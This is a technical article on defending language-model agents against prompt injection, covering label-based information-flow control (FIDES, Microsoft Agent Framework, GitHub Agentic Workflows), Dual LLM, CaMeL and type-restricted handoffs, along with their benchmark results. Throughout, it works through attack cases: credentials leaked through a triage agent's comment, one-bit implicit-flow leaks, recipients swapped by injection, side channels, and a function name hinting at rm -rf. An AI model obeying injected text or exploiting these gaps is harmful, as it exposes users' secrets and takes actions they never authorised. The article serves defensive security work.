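This is an implicit flow, because information escapes through the agent's choice of actions rather than through the data it sends, as in an explicit flow. Refreshing the page has the same effect whatever the report contains, so the call satisfies explicit secrecy.

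Each such choice reveals one bit. Leaking an eight-character password stored as 64 bits would take 64 such choices, which is slow for a person but not for software. The attacker would need a tool that the operator has exempted from the trusted-action rule and whose use outsiders can observe. Web reads are a plausible candidate because operators tend to consider them harmless. Costa and colleagues mention that a search of the public web can show up in a site's visitor statistics.

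A stronger property, non-interference, rules out implicit flows as well. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because once an agent had called any tool able to read private data, it could no longer call any tool able to write public data. They settle for explicit secrecy, the property also used in TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data in Android apps, and in some work on web browsers. The compromise looks reasonable for agents when an attacker can send a whole password in one message and has no reason to send it bit by bit. It would look less reasonable if those direct routes were closed. The model also leaves out information revealed by timing and the size of network packets.

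FIDES treats the agent's answer to its user as harmless and checks only tool calls. This is safe when the answer is displayed as plain text, apart from the misleading summaries discussed earlier. But links and images in the answer can leak data, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

### Who assigns the labels

These checks depend on the labels, so a wrong label can defeat them even if every later step is correct. Suppose the developer of the triage agent knows the repository is public and therefore has `read_file` label every file in it as public. The `.env` file is on the agent's machine but not in the published code. It gets the label (trusted, public), so reading it doesn't make the context private, and `post_comment` accepts the passwords it contains.

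GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol uses a similar rule of thumb. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The confidentiality labels are sound because they follow GitHub's own access settings, but the integrity labels are a guess based on who usually writes in each kind of repository. A private repository may contain a customer's email that someone pasted into an issue, or a bug report that a support system forwarded automatically, and either could carry an injection labelled as trusted. The rule is too strict about a public project's own source code, which it labels as untrusted even after the maintainers have reviewed it.

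GitHub uses a finer scale in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on repository events. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels, based on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has vouched for it:

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Anything by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
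| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Items by anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Items by users the project has explicitly blocked |

The operator sets a minimum level for each workflow, and a filter removes anything lower before the agent reads it. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review code and "unapproved" for triage agents, which have to read what the public writes. An attacker could presumably reach the "unapproved" level by contributing a small fix first.

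Maintainers can raise the integrity level of a single item by adding a designated tag or an emoji reaction to it. This is endorsement, the counterpart of declassification for integrity. Endorsing is easy to do during routine work, so a maintainer can endorse text without having read it carefully. A heart on a useful bug report endorses the whole report, including any paragraph that the maintainer skimmed or that the page did not display. A maintainer's disapproving reaction overrides an endorsement, and blocking a user overrides everything else.

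The design separates knowledge about GitHub from the label check. A component called a guard inspects each response and attaches the labels, and a small reference monitor compares the labels without interpreting them. Adding another data source, such as an issue tracker from a different company, requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. This helps with the third classical requirement, that people should be able to verify the monitor. The guards still need careful review because they contain the guesses about which labels to attach.

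GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write comments at the approved level. It also acknowledges that the system tracks confidentiality but does not yet enforce it, so integrity filtering alone would not stop an agent from copying private material into a public issue. The leak Noma Security found in Agentic Workflows was of this kind.

Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, had to devise their own labels to test it because AgentDojo has none. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it relies on knowing the attacks beforehand, which operators don't. In one banking task, for example, the agent had to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. It never read the subject lines, which were labelled untrusted. It changed the password because it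 saw a large amount, and the policy allowed this because the amount was labelled trusted. But whoever sends a payment chooses the amount as well as the subject line. A bank can vouch that the amount is accurate, but that doesn't mean a stranger should be able to use it to trigger a password change.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol and Copilot

Labels have to travel with the data, often between programs from different companies. Microsoft's method puts them in the Model Context Protocol's `_meta` field, which holds extra information in tool requests and results. A label can apply to a whole message or to one part of it. For instance, a request to post in a channel might be untrusted and public as a whole, while the text of the post is trusted and readable by two named people. A part without its own label takes the label of the part that contains it.

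Programs that don't know about the labels ignore the field, so old and new software can work together. But an old client can connect to a server that sends labels and won't enforce them. The labels are also only as reliable as the server that supplies them, because the client usually can't check them. Microsoft plans to develop a proposal with the protocol's community, but for now the labels are its own convention and not part of the standard.

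Most servers supply no labels. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them between the agent and the server, but someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that computes its labels, and choose a policy for the tool. It takes less work to use the hints that the protocol already lets servers give about their tools. The gateway can label a tool's results as untrusted if the tool reaches the open internet, and as private if it needs a login. These guesses are crude, but they mostly err toward caution.

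GitHub's own server sends labels if the operator turns the feature on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, has experimental support for labels behind a setting called `FIDES_IFC`. It keeps one label for the whole context and enforces built-in policies for some of the GitHub server's tools. When Microsoft announced this support, it didn't cover the rest of those tools or any other server, so that version doesn't meet the first classical requirement, that every action pass through the check.

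Microsoft released the more complete version on 20 May 2026 as an experimental Python feature of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. This version uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private, and a higher one for personal data and credentials) instead of sets of readers. It can therefore keep passwords out of public comments, but it can't by itself express that Priya may read something and Marco may not. Developers can also run it without enforcement to see how labels spread through an existing agent before they start blocking calls.

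According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a release on 2 October made the framework apply security labels to newly discovered tools before the agent can call them. A release on 8 October added a warning for tools that run code written by the model, some of which can't support the FIDES checks. In early November, Microsoft changed the framework to refuse a call if the tool's policy is invalid. These changes all address ways a call might bypass a correct check.

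### Forgotten labels

If a developer forgets to label a tool, the default should be safe. In the May announcement, Microsoft wrote that Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the most permissive label. If the unlabelled tool were a web search, the framework would treat an attacker's text in the results as if the developer had written it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and asked developers whether they wanted a stricter default.

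Microsoft's documentation for the framework instead describes unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public by default, so that a tool that a developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open". It also describes a different fallback, in which unlabelled output takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. If a web search has a trusted query, its unlabelled result would be untrusted under the first default but trusted under the second. Developers are better off setting the labels themselves and testing them.

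Even the stricter default protects only integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads the payroll database, the data it returns will be labelled public, and a rule that limits `post_comment` to public data will let it through. The safe default for confidentiality would be private, but that would also stop an agent from publishing anything after it had used an unlabelled tool, which is probably why Microsoft didn't choose it. Developers can change both defaults.

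### One untrusted item affects the whole run

Since labels only get stricter, one email from a stranger makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task. Microsoft lists this among the framework's current limitations. Confidentiality labels can cause problems just as bad. Once Alex's agent has read the emails from Priya and Marco, everything it writes has the label {Alex}. This stops it from automatically sending the figures to Marco, as intended, but also from automatically answering Priya. An agent that starts by reading the whole inbox will have to ask the user about nearly every reply. With this kind of tracking, Costa and colleagues' basic agent completed 37% of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, down from 75% without it.

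The most developed remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main model's context and have a separate model that has no tools read it. Filtering, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, also keeps untrusted text out of the context, but the agent then can't use what the filter removed.

A more modest remedy is to give the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. An agent given the rules could answer Priya before opening Marco's email. Microsoft suggests this in general terms and has also raised the idea that labels could expire when old messages drop out of the context. Expiry would need care because long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary, and a summary of an untrusted email can preserve the injection after the email has gone. A label should therefore last as long as anything derived from the data.

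### Text the user pastes

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted and public, but users can paste in text that is untrusted or confidential. A pasted email from a stranger would be labelled trusted, which defeats the trusted-action rule, and a pasted confidential contract would be labelled public, which defeats the permitted-flow rule.

The prompt that the employee pasted in Anthropic's internal exercise would have had a trusted label, so a policy that accepts either condition would have let the cloud credentials out. A policy that always requires permitted flow would have stopped this, provided the credentials were labelled correctly and the command that sent them was checked. For credentials, which users hardly ever want to send to a new recipient, the stricter policy seems worth the occasional extra question.

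The theory permits other labels for user messages, and an interface could mark pasted text and attachments as untrusted. But people often paste text because they want the agent to act on it. Someone who pastes a list of errands and writes "do these" has endorsed the list, whereas someone who pastes an email and writes "summarise this" hasn't endorsed any instructions in the email. Software can't reliably tell these cases apart, so it would have to ask the user.

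### Memory and sub-agents

Labels can also disappear when an agent saves data and loads it later. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves a note about it, which a new session loads on Tuesday. If the storage kept only the text, the note no longer has a label, and Agent Framework's documentation says that unlabelled content counts as trusted and public. An injection in the note would then be trusted more than it was on Monday. Microsoft's general safety guidance includes stored chat history and memory services among the boundaries where developers should think about trust.

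In theory, anything a tool writes should keep the label of what went into it, but the difficulty is making every store do this. Microsoft addressed part of this problem on 13 November 2026. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, the framework now gives conservative labels to replayed messages that arrive without one, and rejects altered or incomplete stored conversations. A new experimental option lets developers supply their own function to label what memory services and similar components add to the context, but they still have to know which memories came from outside.

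Sub-agents raise the same problem within a single task. A main agent may ask a second one to research a supplier. The second agent reads a dozen web pages and returns a paragraph, which the main agent receives as the result of a tool call. If the framework computes the label from the call's arguments alone, it labels the answer to a trusted request as trusted and ignores everything the sub-agent read. The correct label is the one the sub-agent's context had when it finished. Where the framework doesn't pass that label back, the developer can declare the sub-agent's output untrusted, just as they would for a tool that fetches web pages.

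## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text

When the model that reads a stranger's email also chooses the next tool call, that one email makes the agent's whole context untrusted. Giving the two jobs to different models avoids this. A planner chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model with no tools. Designs of this kind differ mainly in how much information about that text they let the planner receive.

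### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the basic version of this separation. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes requests from the user and has access to tools. The quarantined model handles anything an outsider might have written, and Willison expects that it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary code that sits between the two models. It runs the tools, stores their results in variables, and gives the planner only the variables' names.

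Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email, and the email contains an instruction to delete every message in the inbox.

| Step | What the planner sees | What the quarantined model sees |
|---|---|---|
| The controller passes on the user's request | The request | Nothing |
| The planner asks for the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it | The name `$VAR1` | Nothing |
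| The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller puts the email's text into the prompt | The name `$VAR1` | The prompt and the whole email, including the injection |
| The quarantined model answers, and the controller stores the answer | The name `$VAR2` and a notice that the summary is ready | Its own answer |
| The planner asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user | The name `$VAR2` | Nothing more |

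The quarantined model may well follow an injected instruction to delete the emails, but it can only write text, so the worst result is a bad summary. The planner, which can delete the emails, never receives that instruction.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then show it to the planner.

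He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner, such as an error message that quotes the contents of `$VAR1`. An attacker can also trick the user into leaking the data by hand. An injected summary might include a block of encoded text and a promise that pasting it into a certain website will produce a funny picture.

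### Altered arguments

The pattern protects the choice of tool calls but not the values passed to them. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address into `$VAR2`, then calls `send_email` with `$VAR2` as the recipient. If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the controller will send the message there, even though the planner never read the attacker's text and chose both steps correctly. The harm is small with a reminder, but the same attack works when the user asks the agent to send Bob a confidential document.

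*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that an injection can't add a call to the plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one of its examples, an agent with access to private notes writes a reply. An injection makes the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, which the agent then sends. Labelling the values and checking the labels before sending stops the leak, but it also blocks legitimate replies, because the agent always computes the reply from the notes.

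### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A simpler way to protect the choice of calls is to make it in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's, based on the principle that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of calls before it reads any data. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it lists two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe. The model may then read the calendar and write the email itself, so this design can work with a single model. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the model fixed the calls and the address before it read the entry.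 The injection can still rewrite the whole body of the email.

The map-reduce pattern also limits what the model reading untrusted text can return. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices gives each file to a separate model without tools, which answers only yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the batch, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect the judgment on any other file. The agent still has to handle the chosen files safely when it sends them on.

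The strictest design, the action selector, never shows the model the results of its actions. A customer service chatbot built this way picks from a short list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order or pointing them to the password settings. Text in the order can't hijack the model because the model never reads it, but the chatbot also can't answer questions about the order.

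A fixed plan would have prevented the theft from the triage agent. If the maintainers only want each issue sorted, the plan could be to read the issue, choose one of five tags, and attach it. The plan doesn't include `read_file`, so the passwords never enter the context. But if the maintainers also want the agent to look at the source files an issue mentions, the planner can't list those files before anyone has read the issue.

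Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and advise developers to build agents that can do less.

### CaMeL: writing the plan as a program

A list of calls can't express much. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the planner write a program instead. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as a combination of the Dual LLM pattern and information-flow tracking. The planner turns the user's request into code in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the code line by line. For the reminder to Bob, the program might look like this:

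```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Since `address` comes from `email`, and a stranger may have written the email, the interpreter treats `address` as untrusted too. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives a suitable policy for this example, which sends the email if the recipient is a known, trusted address and otherwise asks the user. This closes the gap in Willison's own design, because an altered address no longer passes unnoticed.

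Tagging individual values would also let Alex's agent answer Priya after fetching Marco's email. If the emails are in separate variables, a reply that the quarantined model writes from Priya's email alone keeps the label {Alex, Priya}, so the agent can send it to her.

Separating the models can also protect privacy. The planner needs to be a capable model, probably one that runs in the cloud, but a smaller model can extract an address from an email. Willison points out that the smaller model could run on the user's own device, so planning would never require the private data to leave the device.

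CaMeL still needs policy checks to block injections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of the system with these checks on and off. Without them, many injections succeeded, mostly by changing data rather than adding tool calls. In one task, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that read them and ran the matching tools, so whoever wrote the file could choose the tool calls. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

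Narisetty and colleagues report a smaller loss. They say that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The loss evidently varies a good deal with the model and the set-up, so a developer could lose more than seven percentage points.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, which developers pay for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence, the highest token use of any defence in the comparison.

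A less obvious drawback is that CaMeL needs more detailed tool documentation. An ordinary agent calls a tool, looks at the result and works out how to use it. CaMeL's planner has to write code that parses the result before any result exists, so it must know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo and in an industrial benchmark, AssetOpsBench, didn't specify these formats. The researchers had to add them to get reasonable results, which they consider a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a company's own tools but less so for an agent that constantly connects to new servers.

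### Tasks that depend on the data

How well a fixed plan works depends on the task. Costa and colleagues divide tasks into two kinds.

A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data are. "Summarise my top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack" is an example. The planner loads the emails into one variable, has the quarantined model write a summary into a second, and sends the contents of the second to the colleague. These three calls complete the task whatever the emails contain.

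A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls works for all data. An example is "Check my top three emails for a meeting request, and if there is one, create the calendar event". If one of them contains a meeting request, the agent has to call `set_event`; otherwise it has to stop. The planner can't tell which is right without learning something about the emails, which it must not read.

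A program can handle this small case with an "if" statement that tests the quarantined model's answer, but it can only choose between options that the planner wrote into it. With "do everything on my to-do list", the planner can't determine in advance which tools the job will require. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return during the run, whereas FIDES can let its planner read those results.

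Costa and colleagues classified all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, the result is:

| Suite | Independent, no reading needed | Independent, with a quarantined model | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

A planner that never reads untrusted text could in principle complete about four-fifths of the benchmark's tasks. We don't know whether real work has the same mix of tasks. The banking and Slack suites, where over 40% of the tasks are data-dependent, may be closer to what people want from an agent that handles bills and messages.

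### FIDES: opening a variable at a price

FIDES hides less from its planner than Willison's design does. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. It moves a field into a variable only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. After reading an inbox, the planner might see each email's date but see a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of the subject line.

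A call and its arguments can then have different labels. For `send_message`, an operator can require that the planner chose the call and the recipient in a trusted context, but allow the message to contain untrusted text from a variable.

The planner has two tools for working with hidden text. `query_llm` sends a quarantined model a question about a variable and stores the answer in a new variable. `inspect` shows the planner a variable's contents and adds the variable's label to the context. The planner can inspect any variable, but if the contents are untrusted, every later call that requires a trusted context will fail the check, which may prevent the planner from finishing the task.

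To make opening cheaper, FIDES can restrict the type of the quarantined model's answer. With this feature, the agent handles the meeting request in five steps:

1. `read_emails` fetches the three emails into a variable.
2. `query_llm` asks whether any of them requests a meeting and allows only true or false as an answer.
3. `inspect` shows the answer to the planner.
4. If the answer is true, `query_llm` extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
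5. `set_event` creates the event from that variable.

After step 3 the planner's context contains untrusted content, so a strict trusted-action rule would refuse step 5. But FIDES can include a value's type in its label and rank types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept a context whose only untrusted content is one true-or-false value. The attacker controls a single bit of what the planner reads, which isn't enough to hold an instruction. They also control the details of the event, as anyone who requests a meeting does.

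### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and partly with its reasoning model o1. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

With suitable policies switched on, no attack against FIDES succeeded. AgentDojo scored three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. Across all the planners they tested, the discounted cases included Slack messages that the policies allowed, text changes that didn't affect the agent's calls, and blocked calls that the benchmark scored as successful.

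All attacks also failed against the basic planner, which reads everything itself, when it ran under the same policies. In this test, the policy checks provided the security, and the variables let the agent get more done under those checks. With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner, 21 against FIDES, and none against a version that could pass variables along but never open them or query a quarantined model.

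The table shows the share of tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed with no attack present. The averages give each suite equal weight.

| Suite | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

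Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner under the same enforcement, which their table shows is a difference of about eight percentage points. With o1, the difference grew to 16 points. These comparisons favour FIDES because the basic planner does very badly with the checks on. FIDES with GPT-4o still had a completion rate about 34 points lower than an undefended agent's.

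Travel is the exception because most of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they don't leak anything. The checks therefore didn't hurt the basic planner's performance there, while FIDES had to handle variables for no benefit. Using a better model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%.

Some of the lost tasks are ones the policies are meant to stop. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the agent is no longer allowed to schedule a payment. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes. It mixed up variable names, and in one Slack task it unnecessarily tainted the context by fetching the list of channels when the user had already named the channel.

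Costa and colleagues also ran FIDES with its checks off and no attack, to measure how much the rest of the system reduces task completion. With o1, the completion rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic planner's. With GPT-4o, it was 23.7 points lower, so keeping the loss small depends on using a model that can plan around values hidden from it.

Costa and colleagues left the restricted answer types out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so the results provide little evidence about the five-step method above. The planner that never reads untrusted text also completed some tasks that should have been impossible for it, because it guessed correctly, the scoring was lenient, or doing nothing was correct, so small differences between planners may mean very little.

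Later work at Microsoft focused on keeping the planner from opening variables unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. It gives the planner each tool's policy, and before opening a variable the planner must explain why this is necessary and which calls will follow. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Both systems used the same policy checks, so the improvement came entirely from better planning.

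Kolluri and colleagues also tried the approach on a web-browsing agent, using WASP, a benchmark with imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Their software replaced all user-written content on a page with variables and left the site's own buttons and menus visible. No attack succeeded. Without the defence, attacks diverted the agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. With every model, the protected agent completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected one, and often more, because the injections no longer distracted it. With o1 on GitLab, for example, it completed 85.4% of its tasks, up from 62.5%. But the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it can do without reading the post. Writing a comment that responds to what the post says would be harder.

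### Letting only narrow types through

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole defence on restricted answers, which are one feature among several in FIDES. The quarantined agent may send the planner whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may combine these in a structured message called a handoff, but may never include free text in anything the planner reads. The developer limits the length of any list in the handoff because an attacker could spell out a sentence in a long enough series of numbers.

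They tested the idea on three agents whose planners need to know something about untrusted text.

The first agent shops on a simulated website, where a malicious reviewer tries to deter it from choosing the right product. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

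The second arranges meetings by email and has access to the user's private calendar. A malicious correspondent asks it to send them the calendar. The quarantined model turns the correspondent's emails into a list of time slots. The planner compares the slots with the calendar, and a separate model that has never read the correspondent's emails writes the reply.

The third fixes bugs in public software, using reports that anyone can file. The quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code, and returns a handoff with the category of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each entry in the list consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role from a fixed set. A planner uses this handoff to write three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, picks the best plan but returns only its number.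 A final agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code. Unlike in Willison's design, the quarantined agent has a command line, so the protection also depends on the isolated container it runs in.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
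| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros prove little, because Jacob and colleagues used one fixed injection text for each agent. The stronger argument for the method is that no injection, however worded, can fit into a number or a choice from a fixed list. The utility figures are more informative. The shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing, because a few scores or time slots hold nearly everything the planner needs from the text. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successful repairs, because a bug report explains in ordinary language what went wrong and why, and line numbers and categories leave out much of that explanation.

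Someone also has to design the handoff, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one that worked for bug fixing. Designing a handoff suits a developer who builds one agent for one job, but a general assistant would need a new one for each kind of request.

Relaxing the rule to let short pieces of text through may still leave room for an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read outside documentation as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025) wondered whether this format is safe in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. An attacker might name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which is 29 characters long and alludes to a Unix command for deleting files.

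A narrow type also doesn't make a value true. An attacker who posts enough fake reviews can move the median, and a dishonest bug report can send the repair agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception, which they consider a separate problem from prompt injection. The distinction may not matter much to an operator. If a quarantined model reads an invoice and returns only a number, the operator can still lose money if that number is the amount to pay and it's wrong.

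### Isolation between applications

A system can also separate applications from each other, instead of separating planning from reading. Jacob and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as having a "hub-and-spoke architecture", in which individual queries to a language model run in isolated environments. This is meant to stop an injection that takes over one environment, such as a recipe service's, from reaching the data or tools that belong to the user's email. Isolation doesn't protect an application from text that it reads itself, so an email application that can both read and send messages still needs one of the other designs inside its own environment.

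### Wrong content and side channels

Even where the separation works, an injection can change the contents of a permitted call. In the Slack example above, one of the three emails could tell the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, and the agent would send it to the right colleague in the user's name. The full trusted-action rule, which also covers arguments, would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of outside emails, which is what the user asked for. An operator can sensibly require trusted values for account numbers and recipients, where one wrong value does lasting harm and a trusted source often exists, but somebody has to read the body of a message before it is sent or accept the risk that an injection has changed it.

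A variable's value can be hidden from the planner and still leak through side channels, which are observable effects of the value on how the program behaves. The program may take longer for some values than for others, or stop with an error for some and finish normally for the rest. Anyone who can observe the difference learns something about the hidden value, even though no tool call contained it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated working side channels against their own system. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover side channels either.

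Implicit flows, like the one in the status-page example, can also leak more data when the planner writes programs, because a loop can quickly repeat a choice that reveals information and nobody reads the program before it runs. These leaks are still harder to exploit than an altered recipient, because the attacker needs a plan that happens to contain a suitable branch or error, and some way to observe the outcome. Tracking every branch and possible error would prevent more of these leaks but make the interpreter larger and harder to verify.

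## Tracing which input influenced a tool call

A single label for the whole context never misses an influence, but by the end of a long run the checks may refuse nearly every consequential action. Security researchers call this label creep. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) defends the single label anyway, because no general procedure can decide whether a piece of text influenced a model's decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts a single label for now but treats finer tracking as an open research problem.

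Finer tracking tries to identify which inputs influenced a particular call or one of its arguments. Some systems remove the inputs they judge irrelevant before the model writes the call, so the removed text can't affect it directly. Others keep all the text and trace where each value came from. A wrong judgment usually reduces utility in the first kind of system, but can weaken security in the second.

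### A payment that one rule refuses and another allows

Suppose a user writes, "Pay my landlord £900, account 4471, and use the reference she gave in her email." The agent reads the email, which is untrusted, and writes this call:

`send_money(recipient="4471", amount=900, reference="Flat 2, March")`

With one label for the whole context, the trusted-action rule refuses the payment because the model had read an outsider's text. A per-argument check gives each value its own label and its own requirement:

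| Argument | Source of the value | Least trusted source allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | User's request | User's request | Passes |
| Amount | User's request | User's request | Passes |
| Reference | Landlord's email | Any source | Passes |

The payment goes through. If the email contained an injection that gave 8820 as the landlord's new account, and the model used that number, the recipient would come from the email and the check would block the call.

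FIDES can get the same result by keeping the email in a variable that the planner never opens. Per-argument tracing is meant to achieve it even after the planner has read the email. Labelling the values separately isn't enough if the software then combines the labels. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that labels each variable but joins the labels of all the arguments before checking them, so one untrusted argument can get the whole call rejected.

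The per-argument check wouldn't help if the user had written "pay the bill in my landlord's email", because the account number would then come from the email. It also wouldn't stop an injection that led the agent to make the correct payment twice, since every value would be right, but a limit of one payment per task would prevent the second payment.

### Removing inputs that made no difference

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a method that takes a request and a set of labelled inputs, such as documents or earlier messages. The method looks for a smaller set of inputs, with a less restrictive label, from which the model can produce a similar answer. It then returns the answer generated from the smaller set, with only that set's label.

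This would help in the case of Alex and Marco. The reply "Thanks, I'll call you tomorrow" had the label {Alex} only because the agent had also read Priya's email. The model can write the same reply without that email, so the reply can have the label {Alex, Marco} and go to Marco.

Similarity between the answers is an estimate, but the label is reliable because the model generated the final answer without the dropped inputs. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore claim in the 2024 version of the paper that the method never assigns an overly permissive label. They built one version that puts retrieved inputs in the prompt and another that uses a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which predicts words partly by looking up similar passages. In over 85% of cases in tests on agent conversations, their method gave a more permissive label than a baseline that used the model's introspection.

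Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RTBAS* that the method only labels an answer. It has no policy check and doesn't carry labels through tool calls, so the 85% figure doesn't measure blocked attacks or avoided refusals. They also estimate that the search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical scheme with four to six levels of labels.

Their own system, RTBAS, replaces the search with a prediction:

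1. The software divides the agent's history into labelled regions.
2. A screener predicts which regions matter for the next step.
3. The software joins the labels of those regions.
4. It removes every region that the joined label doesn't cover.
5. The model writes the next tool call from what remains, and the call gets the joined label.
6. Ordinary code compares that label with the tool's policy and asks the user if the call fails.

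Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a second language model that acts as a judge. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The scores come from a small open model, so the method also works when the agent runs on a closed model.

They argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. If it wrongly excludes an untrusted email, the software removes it before the model sees it. If it wrongly includes the email, the call gets a stricter label than necessary. Either mistake can spoil the task, but neither lets text influence a call without affecting the call's label.

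This argument covers the text the model reads, but the screener reads the whole history, including any injection. Suppose the user has a private note saying not to pay the landlord until Friday. An injection might cause the screener to judge the note irrelevant. The software would then remove both the note and the injection, and the model would make the payment from a context containing only trusted text. The attacker would have influenced the payment by affecting what was removed, which is an implicit flow. This gives the attacker much less control than choosing the recipient would, but it is an exception to the claim.

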